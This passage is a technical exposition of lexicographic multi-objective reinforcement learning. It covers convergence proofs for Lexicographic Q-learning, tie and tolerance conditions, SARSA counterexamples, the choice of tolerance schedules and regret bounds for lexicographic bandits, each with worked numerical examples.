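4. For every state and action, the learning rates lie between 0 and 1, their sum over time is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.
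5. The tolerance satisfies $0<\tau<\min_{i,s,a\ne a'}|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a')|$.

A learning rate of $1/n$ at the $n$-th visit to a state-action pair satisfies the fourth condition, but a constant rate does not, because its squares sum to infinity. The condition also requires the agent to visit every pair infinitely often, since the learning rates for each pair must sum to infinity and an estimate changes only when the agent visits its pair. In a task that never restarts, a one-way door violates this requirement because the agent can't return to the states it left.

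Exploration has to fade for the final policy to be optimal, but slowly enough that the agent never stops trying any action. Singh and colleagues prove that $\varepsilon=c/n(s)$ achieves both if every state is reachable from every other, where $n(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$ and $c$ lies between 0 and 1. The count has to be per state. If $\varepsilon=1/t$ at time step $t$ and the agent visits some state only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the exploration probabilities at those visits add up to a finite number, and exploration there eventually stops. This schedule still satisfies the condition given by Skalse and colleagues, who require only that each state's exploration probabilities add up to infinity over all time steps.

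A valid schedule can still explore too slowly to be useful. With three actions and $c=0.9$, a million visits to a state produce on average about four exploratory tries of each action. A schedule of $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$ also meets both requirements and produces about 670 tries of each.

These results hold only in the limit. Skalse and colleagues say their algorithms guarantee a safe policy at the end of learning, but not safe behavior during it.

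### How the proof works

The proof treats learning as a noisy process that shrinks an error, and it uses a general lemma about such processes. Singh and colleagues state the lemma in the form needed here, as a slight extension of earlier results. Let $D_t(x)$ be the error of entry $x$ in a finite table at time $t$, and let it change by

$$D_{t+1}(x)=(1-\alpha_t(x))\,D_t(x)+\alpha_t(x)\,F_t(x)$$

Here $F_t(x)$ is the error of the new target. The lemma concludes that every $D_t(x)$ tends to zero with probability one if the learning rates satisfy condition 4, the variance of $F_t$ grows no faster than the square of the current error, and

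$$\left\|\mathbb{E}[F_t\mid\text{past}]\right\|\le\kappa\,\|D_t\|+c_t,\qquad\kappa<1,\quad c_t\to0$$

The bars denote the largest absolute entry. The error of the average target must therefore be at most a fixed fraction of the largest current error, plus a disturbance $c_t$ that converges to zero. The lexicographic proof depends on $c_t$, which was absent from earlier versions of the lemma.

Objective 1 comes first, so no filter applies to it and its update is ordinary Q-learning over all actions. Let $D_t$ be $Q_1-q_1$, where $q_1$ contains the optimal Q-values. Because taking a maximum never magnifies differences, the expected target differs from $q_1$ by at most $\gamma_1$ times the largest current error. The lemma therefore applies with $\kappa=\gamma_1$ and $c_t=0$, so $Q_1$ converges to $q_1$. This holds however the agent chooses its actions, as long as it keeps trying all of them.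 If $\gamma_1=1$ and every policy terminates, the same argument works with a norm that weights states differently, which the lemma permits.

Next, the surviving sets stop changing. Let $g$ be the gap on objective 1 and suppose every estimate is within $e$ of the true value. An action that is truly best has an estimate at most $2e$ below the highest one, so it survives if $2e\le\tau$. An action that is not best has an estimate at least $g-2e$ below the highest, so the filter removes it if $g-2e>\tau$. Both hold in every state once

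$$e<\tfrac12\min(\tau,\;g-\tau)$$

The right-hand side is positive exactly when $\tau$ lies strictly between 0 and $g$. In the three-action example, where the gap is 0.1, a tolerance of 0.05 requires every estimate on objective 1 to be within 0.025 of its true value. Because $Q_1$ converges, the errors stay below this limit after some finite time $T$, so $\hat A_1(s)=A_1(s)$ in every state from then on. The agent cannot tell when $T$ has passed.

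After $T$, the update for objective 2 is ordinary Q-learning in the smaller problem that contains only the surviving actions. Before $T$ it may have used the wrong sets, and this is where the disturbance term does its work. Define

$$c_t=\gamma_2\max_s\left|\max_{a\in\hat A_1(s)}Q_2(s,a)-\max_{a\in A_1(s)}Q_2(s,a)\right|$$

This is the largest error that a wrong filter can add to a target, and after $T$ it is exactly zero. The lemma therefore applies to objective 2 as well, and $Q_2$ converges to the solution of the restricted Bellman equation from the previous section. The sets $\hat A_2$ then stop changing, so the same argument applies to objective 3, and so on through the last objective. From then on, the agent chooses only lexicographically optimal actions except when it explores, and exploration decays to zero.

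Early errors continue to affect the estimates, because the lemma guarantees only that later targets outweigh them. With a learning rate of $1/n$, an estimate is the average of all its targets so far. If wrong filters made the first 1,000 targets 40 too high and all later targets are correct, the estimate is still 4 too high after 10,000 updates and 0.04 too high after a million.

Theorem 2 extends the result to Double Q-learning under the same conditions. Each table's update now uses values from the other, so the target for $Q_i^A$ equals the ordinary Q-learning target plus $\gamma_i$ times the difference between the two tables at the selected action. The proof applies the lemma a second time to show that this difference vanishes. Once both tables use the same settled set for action selection, the average update pulls their difference towards a value no larger than $\gamma_i$ times the largest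 current difference. The difference therefore converges to zero and can be treated as another vanishing disturbance, so the induction over objectives proceeds as before.

### Why the 1998 argument fails without a tolerance

The 1998 algorithm is Lexicographic Q-learning with $\tau=0$, and Gábor and colleagues' convergence argument for it also relies on the surviving sets eventually becoming constant. They reason that because the first component converges and the number of actions is finite, the set of maximising actions must eventually stop changing. Convergence of the values does not imply this, and the set may be wrong even if it does stop changing.

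Even a small planning problem without noise shows this. In state X, the agent can stop for a reward of 9 on objective 1, or move to Y for no immediate reward. In Y it earns 1 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, Y is worth 10, so moving is worth 9 and ties with stopping. On objective 2, moving earns 5 and stopping earns nothing, so the agent should move. Value iteration from a starting guess of zero values Y at 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, always below 10. Moving therefore always looks worse than stopping, so an exact filter removes it at every pass and the planner ends with 0 on objective 2 instead of 5. From a starting guess of 20, the estimates approach 10 from above and the filter removes stopping. With a tolerance of 0.1, the filter eventually keeps both actions from either starting point. Starting from zero, moving survives from the 44th pass onwards.

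In 2004, Gábor and colleagues corrected their paper's conversion of constrained problems into unconstrained ones, but they did not change this step.

### Ties and the fifth condition

Condition 5 is too strict as printed and needs a correction. This point and the SARSA counterexample below are independent checks, not published findings. The condition requires a positive tolerance smaller than the minimum difference in value over all pairs of different actions. If two actions tie, that minimum is zero, so no positive tolerance can satisfy the condition. In the three-action example, actions a and b are both worth 10 on objective 1, so the theorem would not apply. The paper defines the value of every action in a terminal state as 0, so the theorem would also exclude any task that has a terminal state and more than one action.

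The minimum in the theorem should range over *non-zero* differences, because the proof uses only the distance between the best actions and those that are not best. Taken literally, the theorem also includes zero differences, so it would cover only problems without ties, where objective 1 alone determines the policy and the other objectives never matter. In a finite problem, the minimum over non-zero differences is positive whenever any exist, and every step of the Q-learning proof then holds.

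For objective 2 and below, $q_i$ must be the value when the agent takes only surviving actions from the next step onwards, because the tables converge to those values. The corrected condition is still stricter than necessary. If the best action in a state is worth 10 and two poor ones are worth 3 and 3.001, the condition requires a tolerance below 0.001, even though the filter doesn't need to separate the poor actions. The supplement also drops the assumption of a single constant tolerance. Choosing $\tau$ when the gap is unknown is a separate problem.

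### A case where SARSA learns the wrong policy

The induction requires objective 1 to converge first, independently of the lower-priority objectives. It does so under Q-learning because its update target does not depend on the agent's next action. Under SARSA, the target does depend on the next action, which objective 2 influences.

Consider a task with one state, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action a gives a reward of 1 on objective 1 and 0 on objective 2, and leaves the agent in the same state. Action b gives 9.5 on objective 1 and 10 on objective 2, and ends the episode. Taking a forever gives a return of $1/(1-0.9)=10$ on objective 1, compared with 9.5 for b, so the lexicographically optimal policy always takes a. A tolerance of 0.2 is well below this gap of 0.5. There are no ties outside the terminal state, so the correction to condition 5 does not affect this example.

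SARSA estimates the value of what the agent actually does, so the estimate for a depends on the agent's habits.

| Agent's behaviour | $Q_1$ of a | $Q_1$ of b | Does b survive objective 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 10 | 9.5 | no |
| Always b | 9.55 | 9.5 | yes |
| a or b at random | 9.59 | 9.5 | yes |

If the agent always takes b, then taking a once and b afterwards is worth $1+0.9\times9.5=9.55$ on objective 1. This is only 0.05 better than b, so both actions remain candidates. On objective 2, b is worth 10 and a is worth $0.9\times10=9$, so the agent prefers b. It therefore keeps taking b, its estimates stay correct for that behaviour, and it permanently loses 0.5 on objective 1.

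An agent can develop this habit even if it first chooses at random. Its estimate for a then settles near 9.59, which is within the tolerance of 9.5, so objective 2 makes it prefer b. The agent would remove b only if its estimate for a rose above 9.7, which would require taking a more than five times in six. But an agent that prefers b takes a only when it explores, which with two actions is at most half the time. Expected SARSA has the same stable outcome because it averages over the same behaviour. The agent can fail even with objective 1 alone, because both actions stay within the tolerance and it can keep choosing between them at random.

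The proof fails at the step involving the disturbance term. For ordinary SARSA, Singh and colleagues write the target as the Q-learning target plus a correction equal to $\gamma$ times the difference between the estimate of the action taken next and the highest estimate. The correction vanishes if the agent is greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of taking any action other than the one with the highest estimate tends to zero. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, states the standard result with the same requirement. For a variant of Expected SARSA that gives extra weight to the worst next action, *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019) likewise assumes that the policy becomes greedy, and also that the extra weight shrinks to zero.

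A lexicographic agent with a tolerance may settle on any action within $\tau$ of the best on objective 1, so it need not become greedy on that objective. The supplement nevertheless assumes that the chosen action attains the maximum, and therefore that the correction vanishes. In the example, the correction tends to $0.9\times0.05=0.045$ in size rather than to zero. Truly tied actions do have equal estimates once learning has converged, but the proof cannot rely on this because convergence is what it is meant to establish.

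Singh and colleagues' second theorem covers agents that never stop exploring and choose each action with a fixed probability set by its rank, but it does not establish convergence in the SARSA case either. Its proof requires that a small change in the estimates never causes a larger change in the value the agent expects from a state, and the tolerance violates this condition. If the estimate for a rises from 9.699 to 9.701 while b stays at 9.5, the agent switches from b to a, and the value it expects on objective 1 jumps from 9.5 to 9.701.

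Q-learning escapes the trap because its target for a is $1+0.9\max(Q_1(a),Q_1(b))$, even if the agent takes b next. Starting from an estimate of 9.55, the first target is $1+0.9\times9.55=9.595$. Each update raises the estimate and therefore the next target, so both rise towards 10, the only fixed point. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate passes 9.7 after 41 updates, the filter removes b, and the agent changes to a. More generally, the target for an objective in Q-learning depends only on the estimates for that objective and the ones above it. In SARSA, lower objectives also affect the targets for higher ones, because they influence which action the agent takes next.

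The conference version and the version Skalse and colleagues posted in December 2022 both have the theorem in this form, and there appears to be no erratum. Tercan and Prabhu later described the few existing methods for lexicographic tasks as heuristics without guarantees, which is too sweeping because Lexicographic Q-learning has a guarantee under a strict order.

A builder who wants SARSA for its caution during learning can restore convergence with a smaller tolerance. When the agent is not exploring, the action it takes is at most $\tau$ below the best estimate, so each target is at most $\gamma\tau$ too low. Through repeated updates this can grow to $\gamma\tau/(1-\gamma)$ but no further, and in the limit SARSA does not overestimate. A best action therefore keeps an estimate of at least $v_1-\gamma\tau/(1-\gamma)$, while an action that is not best has at most $v_1-g$. The filter is certain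 to remove the second if these differ by more than $\tau$, which works out to

$$\tau<(1-\gamma)\,g$$

From then on, the agent takes only truly best actions except when exploring, its behaviour is optimal on objective 1, and the SARSA estimates converge to the right values. The same reasoning applies to each lower objective, with its own gap and discount factor. In the example, the bound is $0.1\times0.5=0.05$, exactly where always taking b stops being stable. At a discount factor of 0.99, the tolerance would have to be less than a hundredth of the gap.

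## Choosing the tolerance: how error in one objective reaches the next

Errors in objective 1 affect objective 2 through the filter, and the tolerance τ determines how large they can be before the filter wrongly keeps or removes an action. Setting τ too small has different consequences from setting it too large.

### What a wrong filter does

In the three-action example, the true values on objective 1 are 10 for a, 10 for b and 9.9 for c. Suppose the agent estimates them at 10.02, 9.99 and 9.90, and knows objective 2 exactly.

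| τ | Cut-off | Actions kept | Choice | True value, objective 1 | True value, objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.02 | a | a | 10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 9.97 | a, b | b | 10 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 9.82 | a, b, c | c | 9.9 | 50 |

With no tolerance, the filter misses a true tie and discards b. A tolerance of 0.2 makes it accept a false tie, so the agent gives up 0.1 on objective 1 for a gain on objective 2, which violates the strict order.

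More data corrects a split tie but not a false one. With any fixed positive tolerance, the estimates for a and b eventually differ by less than the tolerance, and b is kept again. At τ = 0.2, c is kept however accurate the estimates become, because its true value is within 0.2 of the best. Splitting the tie between a and b also loses no value on objective 1. A small tolerance is therefore the safer choice for a designer who has two objectives and does not know the gap.

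The repair can be slow because the agent tries a removed action only when it explores. The estimate for that action therefore comes from few observations and stays inaccurate, which helps keep the action removed.

A wrong filter also distorts the values of earlier states, because the update for objective 2 takes its maximum over the actions that the filter kept in the next state. For example, suppose that in a state P before the three-action decision, the agent can either enter the decision for no immediate reward or stop for 9 on objective 1 and 3 on objective 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering is worth $0.9\times10=9$ on objective 1, the same as stopping, and $0.9\times5=4.5$ on objective 2, so the agent should enter. If the filter at the decision has dropped b, entering appears to be worth 0 on objective 2, and the agent stops. If the filter has kept c, entering appears to be worth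 45 on objective 2 instead of 4.5.

These values stay wrong for a while after the filter is correct again. Suppose b returns when the estimate for entering is 0. The agent keeps stopping until that estimate passes 3, which takes 11 updates at a learning rate of 0.1. If it explores on 5% of its visits to P, it enters about once in 40 visits, so the correction takes about 440 visits, even though both filters are right throughout.

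### The usable window

The convergence proof gave the largest error $e$ at which the filter is sure to be right, for a given tolerance and gap $g$. Turned round, the same condition gives the tolerances that are sure to work for a given error:

$$2e\le\tau<g-2e$$

Such a τ exists only if $e<g/4$, so no tolerance is certain to work unless the estimates are accurate to within a quarter of the gap. The best choice is $\tau=g/2$, because it leaves the same margin against both kinds of mistake.

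In the example, the largest error is 0.02 and the gap is 0.1, so the window runs from 0.04 to just under 0.06. Any tolerance from 0.03 to just under 0.12 gives the right answer for the estimates in the table. The window is narrower because every tolerance in it must work even for the worst arrangement of errors of that size.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The filter compares actions in the same state, so an error that all of them share has no effect. Estimates of 8.02, 7.99 and 7.90 that are all off by about 2 still lead to the right choice at τ = 0.05. Shared errors are common early in learning, when the actions in a state lead to similar states whose values the agent has not yet learned.

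The agent needs many more observations when the tolerance is far from the middle of the window. In the introduction's noisy version of the example, each observed reward on objective 1 has a standard deviation of 1. At τ = 0.05, the agent needs about 4,300 observations of each action to reduce to 1% the chance that a's average beats b's by more than the tolerance. At τ = 0.01 it needs about 108,000, because the number grows with $1/\tau^2$. A tolerance of 0.09 leaves only 0.01 between the cut-off and c, so telling c from b takes a similarly large number of observations.

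Each objective has its own window for τ. If objective 1 is a collision probability with a gap of 0.001, and objective 2 is a travel time with errors of up to 2 seconds, a single τ would have to be below 0.001 for the first and at least 4 for the second. Skalse and colleagues avoid this conflict in their supplement, where the general form of the algorithm lets the tolerance depend on the objective, the state, the time step and the current estimates.

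### The limiting loss on the first two objectives

A designer who does not know the gap may pick a tolerance above it. Proposition 1 of Skalse and colleagues limits the damage for any positive τ. In the limit, the agent's shortfall from a lexicographically optimal policy is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

on objective 1, and at most the same amount on objective 2. With τ = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 5.

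For objective 1, the bound follows from the loss formula, as it did for slack, because each action the agent takes loses at most τ. Skalse and colleagues show that no smaller bound is possible, using an example with one state where one action earns a small reward δ at every step and the other earns nothing. With δ = 0.05, the best policy is worth 5. Taking the worthless action once loses 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.05 lets the agent take it every time and earn 0. The agent then loses the best policy's entire value on objective 1, which equals the bound of 5.

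Once the estimates on objective 1 are accurate enough, a filter that is too wide keeps all the right actions and adds some wrong ones. These extra actions can only raise the best attainable value on objective 2. The agent then picks an action within τ of the best on objective 2, so it loses at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ in total on that objective.

If objective 2 is the last, a builder can avoid this second loss by omitting its tolerance, since there is no lower objective to protect. Alcaraz (2026) drops the tolerance at the last objective for this purpose in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms.

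For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 1 on objective 1 at a discount factor of 0.99, τ can be at most 0.01. Since τ must also be at least $2e$, the estimates must be accurate to within 0.005. With rewards between 0 and 1, Q-values can reach 100 at that discount factor, so the permitted error is one part in 20,000 of the maximum Q-value. In an undiscounted task that ends, the loss is at most τ times the expected number of steps.

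The algorithm uses a tolerance both to select actions and to compute the update for a lower objective, and code may set the two to different values. Proposition 1 also requires the update's tolerance to be eventually no larger than the one for selection. Otherwise the update counts actions that the agent will never take. Suppose stopping in P were worth 20 on objective 2, the update used a tolerance of 0.2 and selection used 0.05. Entering would appear to be worth 45, because the update counts c. The agent would enter, take b, and get 4.5 instead of 20.

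The proposition also does not show that the policy converges. With τ = 0.1 in the three-action example, c lies exactly on the cut-off, so noise can keep moving it in and out of the surviving set forever, making the agent alternate between b and c.

Skalse and colleagues also state the result for SARSA, but the second bound is false in that case because the tolerance affects the estimates for objective 1. The following counterexample is an unpublished, independent check with a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.2.

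| State and action | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, go | 0 | 100 | Z |
| X, stop | 8.5 | 0 | end |
| Z, careful | 1 | 0 | Z |
| Z, careless | 0.9 | 1 | Z |
| Z, quit | 0 | 0 | end |

Acting carefully for ever makes Z worth 10 on objective 1, so going is worth 9 and beats stopping. The lexicographically optimal policy goes and earns 100 on objective 2. In Z, careful and careless differ by only 0.1 on objective 1, so the filter keeps both, and the agent chooses careless because it is better on objective 2. Under this behaviour, Z is worth 9 on objective 1 and going is worth 8.1. SARSA learns this value, and the filter removes going because it is 0.4 below stopping. The agent then earns 0 on objective 2, a loss of 100 when the claimed bound is 2. Q-learning estimates the value of going as 9, so the filter keeps it. The bound on objective 1 does hold for SARSA whenever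 it settles on one policy, and here the loss on that objective is 0.5.

### Why the bound stops at the second objective

No bound of this kind holds from objective 3 on, as two actions in a single decision are enough to show.

| Action | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| right | 9.96 | 6 | 0 |

Under the strict order, the agent takes left. With τ = 0.05 and exact estimates, both actions pass the filter for objective 1. Left is worse by 1 on objective 2, so the filter removes it. The agent then takes right, which loses 0.04 on objective 1, gains 1 on objective 2 and loses 100 on objective 3. The filter would still remove left if the loss on objective 3 were a million.

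The guarantee for objective 2 relied on the right actions still being available at that stage. They may be eliminated before objective 3, because an action that should have been ruled out at objective 1 can score higher than them on objective 2. Skalse and colleagues give the same reason and conclude that the result cannot extend further without additional assumptions.

With three objectives, a smaller error in τ isn't always better either. In this example, a tolerance of 0.03 gives 100 on objective 3, a tolerance of 0.05 gives 0, and a tolerance of 1 gives 100 again, because left then passes both filters. So if two tolerances give the same result on objective 3, the tolerances between them may still give a different one.

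This is consistent with the slack bound of Wray and colleagues, which holds for every objective but does not limit the distance from the lexicographically optimal policy. They measure the loss on objective $i$ against the best value attainable with the actions that survived the earlier filters, slack included. Li and Czarnecki use a similar measure. In the example, right is the only action that survives to objective 3, so the loss by this measure is zero.

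### Fixed and proportional tolerances

To set a fixed tolerance, a designer must know the scale of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues suggest using a proportion of the best estimate instead, $\tau=\sigma\,|\max_a Q_i(s,a)|$, with σ between 0 and 1. In their experiments, σ was 0.01 on randomly generated problems, 0.05 on a grid task and a road intersection, and 0.001 on a cart-balancing task. In a separate test on the cart-balancing task, performance changed fairly gradually with the tolerance. The fifty-fold spread in σ across the experiments suggests that the proportion still needs tuning for each task.

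The absolute value in the formula matters because the first objective in the safety tasks is a cost, whose values are negative. The paper omits it when listing the experimental settings. If the best estimate is −2 and σ is 0.05, the formula without the absolute value gives a tolerance of −0.1. The cut-off is then −1.9, which is higher than the best estimate, so no action qualifies.

Even in its correct form, this rule fails near zero. If objective 1 is a penalty for collisions, the best value in a safe state is 0, and so is the tolerance. Noise then breaks ties between safe actions, which objective 2 should decide. The rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point for the rewards. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward changes no preference, but at a discount factor of 0.99 it adds 100 to every Q-value and can add 1 to a 1% tolerance.

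Alcaraz considers both a fixed margin and a margin proportional to the difference between the largest and smallest estimates in a state. His example has two objectives, avoiding violations of a norm and earning reward.

| Action | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

A fixed margin of 0.3 keeps a and c, and the agent takes c. A margin of 10% of the range puts the cut-off at −0.1, which keeps only a.

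Adding a constant to the rewards or rescaling them does not affect this rule, but it fails when all actions tie. If only a and b from the three-action example were available, with estimates of 10.02 and 9.99, the range would be 0.03 and a 10% tolerance would be 0.003, so the filter would drop b. More data does not help, because the tolerance shrinks with the range as the estimates converge. A single disastrous action causes the opposite problem. If crashing is worth −1,000 and every other action is worth between 0 and 10, the tolerance is about 100 and the filter keeps all the others. A small fixed minimum for the tolerance solves the first problem and a fixed maximum solves the second, but choosing either again requires knowing the scale of the rewards.

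Alcaraz gives two reasons for a margin. It stops the filter from discarding an action over a small difference, such as 0.999 against 0.998, between values that have not fully converged, and it lets the agent accept a small risk of a violation for a larger reward. These two reasons call for margins of different sizes. In one of his grid tests, an agent with a margin of 1 committed one violation by crossing a forbidden pavement tile and earned more reward than the strict agent. The rule applies separately in every state, so on a longer route this margin could permit a violation at each decision, although he describes it as tolerating one violation.

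A tolerance is also poorly suited to granting deliberate slack. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, by Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, treats slack as a limit on the total expected cost from the start state. In its example, one route costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, while the other costs 1 and 0. With a total slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the second route with probability 0.3, which lowers the expected second cost to 0.7. A per-state margin of 0.3 excludes that route. Citing earlier work, the paper notes that per-state margins can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the total slack. It is therefore better to state deliberate slack as a constraint and keep τ for estimation error.

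### Tolerances that shrink

Any fixed τ may exceed the gap. Letting τ fall towards zero during learning eventually brings it below every gap, but Skalse and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee the right policy. If τ shrinks faster than the difference between the estimates of two tied actions, the filter keeps removing the action with the lower estimate.

In the noisy three-action example, the difference between the averages for a and b after $n$ observations of each has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. A tolerance of $1/n$ shrinks faster than this. After 1,000 observations it is 0.001, while the standard deviation is about 0.045, so the filter breaks the tie between a and b 98% of the time, and the percentage rises with more data. A tolerance of $n^{-1/5}$ shrinks slowly enough that, from some point on, it always exceeds the difference. It is 0.25 after 1,000 observations and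 falls below the gap of 0.1 after 100,000, after which the filter removes c.

When estimates depend on other estimates, the same schedule can fail. Take the earlier example in which stopping in X is worth 9 on objective 1, and moving leads to Y, which earns 1 per step for ever. At a discount factor of 0.9 the two tie, and moving is better by 5 on objective 2. Let a learner with a simulator start all estimates at zero and update every action equally often, with a learning rate of $1/n$. There is no noise. The error in Y's value then follows

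$$E_n=\left(1-\frac{0.1}{n}\right)E_{n-1}\approx 9.36\,n^{-0.1}$$

The estimate for moving has the same error. After a million updates it is still 2.35 too low, while a tolerance of $n^{-1/5}$ has fallen to 0.06. The filter removes moving at every update, even though the estimates on objective 1 converge to the right values.

A learning rate that falls more slowly, such as $n^{-0.6}$, solves the problem here. This rate still satisfies the conditions of the convergence theorem, and it makes the error in this example shrink roughly as $e^{-0.25\,n^{0.4}}$. With $\tau=n^{-1/5}$, moving returns within 1,000 updates and stays. If the rewards were noisy, the random part of the error would shrink roughly as $n^{-0.3}$, which is also faster than the tolerance.

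The count $n$ in such a schedule must be the number of times the least-tried action has been tried. With the exploration schedule $\varepsilon=c/n(s)$ from the previous section, a removed action can have been tried only about four times after a million visits to a state. A tolerance based on visits to the state would by then be 0.06, but the estimate for the removed action would still be little better than a guess.

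The supplement's general version of Proposition 1 uses the limit of the tolerance τ, so the bound would be zero whenever τ tends to zero. The example of X and Y contradicts this, since the agent loses 5 on objective 2. The second bound therefore holds only if τ has a positive limit or shrinks to zero slowly enough.

### Letting the estimates set the pace

Skalse and colleagues do not specify how slowly the tolerance must decrease. In a footnote, they conjecture that tying its decrease to how fast the Q-values are changing could guarantee a lexicographically optimal policy with high probability. They did not pursue the idea, because it would require extra computation and theory.

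The raw change in the estimates is a poor guide. In the example of X and Y, the millionth update changes the estimates by about 0.0000002, though they are still wrong by 2.35. Most of that stillness comes from the small learning rate. Dividing the change by the learning rate gives the residual, the difference between an estimate and its expected new target, which is 0.235. Let $\rho$ be the largest residual over all states and actions. Taking a maximum never magnifies differences, so the largest error $e$ satisfies $e\le\rho+\gamma e$, and therefore

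$$e\le\frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}$$

In the example this gives 2.35, the exact error. Setting $\tau=2\rho/(1-\gamma)$ always keeps τ at or above $2e$, so the filter never splits a true tie on objective 1. As the estimates converge, $\rho$ tends to zero, τ falls below the gap, and the false ties disappear. Once the set of surviving actions has settled, the same argument applies to objective 2 over those actions, then to each later objective in turn. The conjecture is therefore true with exact residuals, and the agent does not need to know the gap.

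This argument is not in the paper, and it leaves out the hard part of a proof. A learner sees one random target at a time, so it has to estimate the residual by averaging. The proof would have to bound the error in that average for every state and action at once, including those the agent seldom tries. Alcaraz's range-based margin also adapts to the estimates, but it depends on how far apart they are in a state, not on how fast they change, so it does not test the conjecture. Algorithms with finite-episode guarantees instead derive the margin from confidence intervals, and the margin grows from one objective to the next.

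## Guarantees after finitely many episodes

Convergence proofs leave open how much the agent loses while it is still learning, and a regret bound limits that loss. Let $x_k$ be the starting state of episode $k$, $\pi_k$ the agent's policy in that episode, and $v_i^*$ the value of a lexicographically optimal policy on objective $i$. The regret after $K$ episodes is

$$R_i(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[v_i^*(x_k)-v_i^{\pi_k}(x_k)\right]$$

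If the regret over $K$ episodes is at most $100\sqrt K$, the average loss per episode is at most $100/\sqrt K$, which is 1 after 10,000 episodes and 0.1 after a million. This bound does not imply convergence, because the agent may keep making mistakes forever if they become rarer. Convergence does not imply low regret either, since an exploration schedule can satisfy the convergence theorem and still be far too slow.

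Algorithms with regret bounds derive the tolerance τ from confidence intervals, so the designer does not have to choose it, but most need another number instead.

### One decision at a time

In a bandit, the learner has no later states to plan for. The three-action example is a bandit with two objectives. Below, the learner plays $T$ rounds with $A$ actions, and $\tilde O$ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

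*Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (Hüyük and Tekin, 2019) proves that if a learner knows the optimal value on each objective but not which action attains it, its expected regret stays within a fixed limit however long it plays. In the example, the learner looks for an action worth 10 and 5, and can settle on b once b's averages match those values. A similar result holds if the learner knows only near-optimal values.

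Without this knowledge, the regret keeps growing. PF-LEX, the algorithm in the 2021 journal version, has a regret bound of $\tilde O((AT)^{2/3})$. It plays any action whose estimate is uncertain by more than a fixed margin $\varepsilon$, however poor that action looks. Afterwards it filters the actions objective by objective, and each round may lose an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. For a fixed number of actions, the total loss is roughly $1/\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon T$, which is smallest, at about $T^{2/3}$, when $\varepsilon$ is near $T^{-1/3}$. A good single-objective learner loses only about $\sqrt T$. After a million rounds, that is about 1,000, compared with about 10,000 for PF-LEX.

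The PF-LEX bound also uses a lenient measure of regret. It counts a loss on objective $i$ only in rounds where the chosen action is exactly optimal on every objective above $i$, whereas the later papers count losses in every round. If the example had a fourth action worth 9.9 on objective 1 and 0 on objective 2, an agent that always took it would lose 5 on objective 2 in every round, but its regret on that objective would be zero under the lenient measure. Xue, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multiple Trade-offs* that this measure becomes meaningless with infinitely many actions, because a learner can approach the best value of objective 1 without ever reaching it, and its regret on all lower objectives is then zero whatever it does there.

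### How much a lower objective can gain

To bound the regret over all rounds, these papers limit the trade-off between objectives. Let $\mu_i(a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ on objective $i$, and $a^*$ the lexicographically optimal action. The limit λ is a number such that, for every action and every objective after the first,

$$\mu_i(a)-\mu_i(a^*)\le\lambda\max_{j<i}\left\{\mu_j(a^*)-\mu_j(a)\right\}$$

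λ is the most that a lower objective can gain per unit lost on a higher one. In the three-action example, action c gains 45 on objective 2 and loses 0.1 on objective 1, so λ is 450.

This is also the threshold that the weight on objective 1 had to exceed in the introduction, and the two values are always equal for a bandit with two objectives. An algorithm that requires λ therefore requires the same knowledge as the weighted sum, and a main objection to the weighted sum was that a sufficient weight is not known.

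With finitely many actions, λ is always finite. *Lexicographic Lipschitz Bandits* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be infinite when there are infinitely many actions. If the optimal action is worth $[1,1]$ and, for every positive whole number $n$, another is worth $[1-\tfrac1n,2]$, then switching to that other action gains 1 in the second objective and loses only $1/n$ in the first, so no finite λ is large enough for every $n$.

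### Keeping the right action through the filter

The purpose of λ is to stop the filter from discarding the optimal action. In their paper on linear MOMDPs, Xue and colleagues give an example with three actions worth $[5,5,5]$, $[1,5,5]$ and $[4,10,1]$, of which the first is optimal. Ordinary elimination removes an action when its confidence interval lies wholly below that of the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the estimates are exact, but the learner knows only that each is within 0.5 of the truth. On objective 1, elimination removes $[1,5,5]$ and keeps $[4,10,1]$. On objective 2, it removes the optimal action because 5 is well below 10. Only $[4,10,1]$ remains, which is poor on objective 3.

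In this example λ must be at least 5, because the third action gains 5 on objective 2 for a loss of 1 on objective 1. The remedy is to widen the filter from one objective to the next. If every estimate is within $e$ of the true value, the filter allows a difference of $2e$ on objective 1, $(2+4\lambda)e$ on objective 2 and $(2+4\lambda+4\lambda^2)e$ on objective 3. With $\lambda=5$ and $e=0.5$, these widths are 1, 11 and 61, so the learner keeps the optimal action. It also keeps the action worth $[4,10,1]$, but the first filter is guaranteed to remove that action once $e$ falls below 0.25. With $\lambda=1$, the second width would be only 3, and the learner would discard the optimal action as before.

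The proof that these widths suffice takes the objectives in order. On objective 1, no action is truly better than $a^*$. Errors in the two estimates can make another action look better than $a^*$ by at most $2e$, so $a^*$ survives. Any other surviving action has an estimate within $2e$ of the highest, and estimation error can add another $2e$, so its true loss is at most $4e$.

The action with the highest estimate on objective 2 has already passed the first filter, so it loses at most $4e$ on objective 1 compared with $a^*$. By the definition of λ, it gains at most $4\lambda e$ on objective 2. The errors in the two actions' estimates add at most $2e$, so its estimate exceeds that of $a^*$ by at most $(2+4\lambda)e$, and $a^*$ passes the second filter too. The same reasoning gives each later row.

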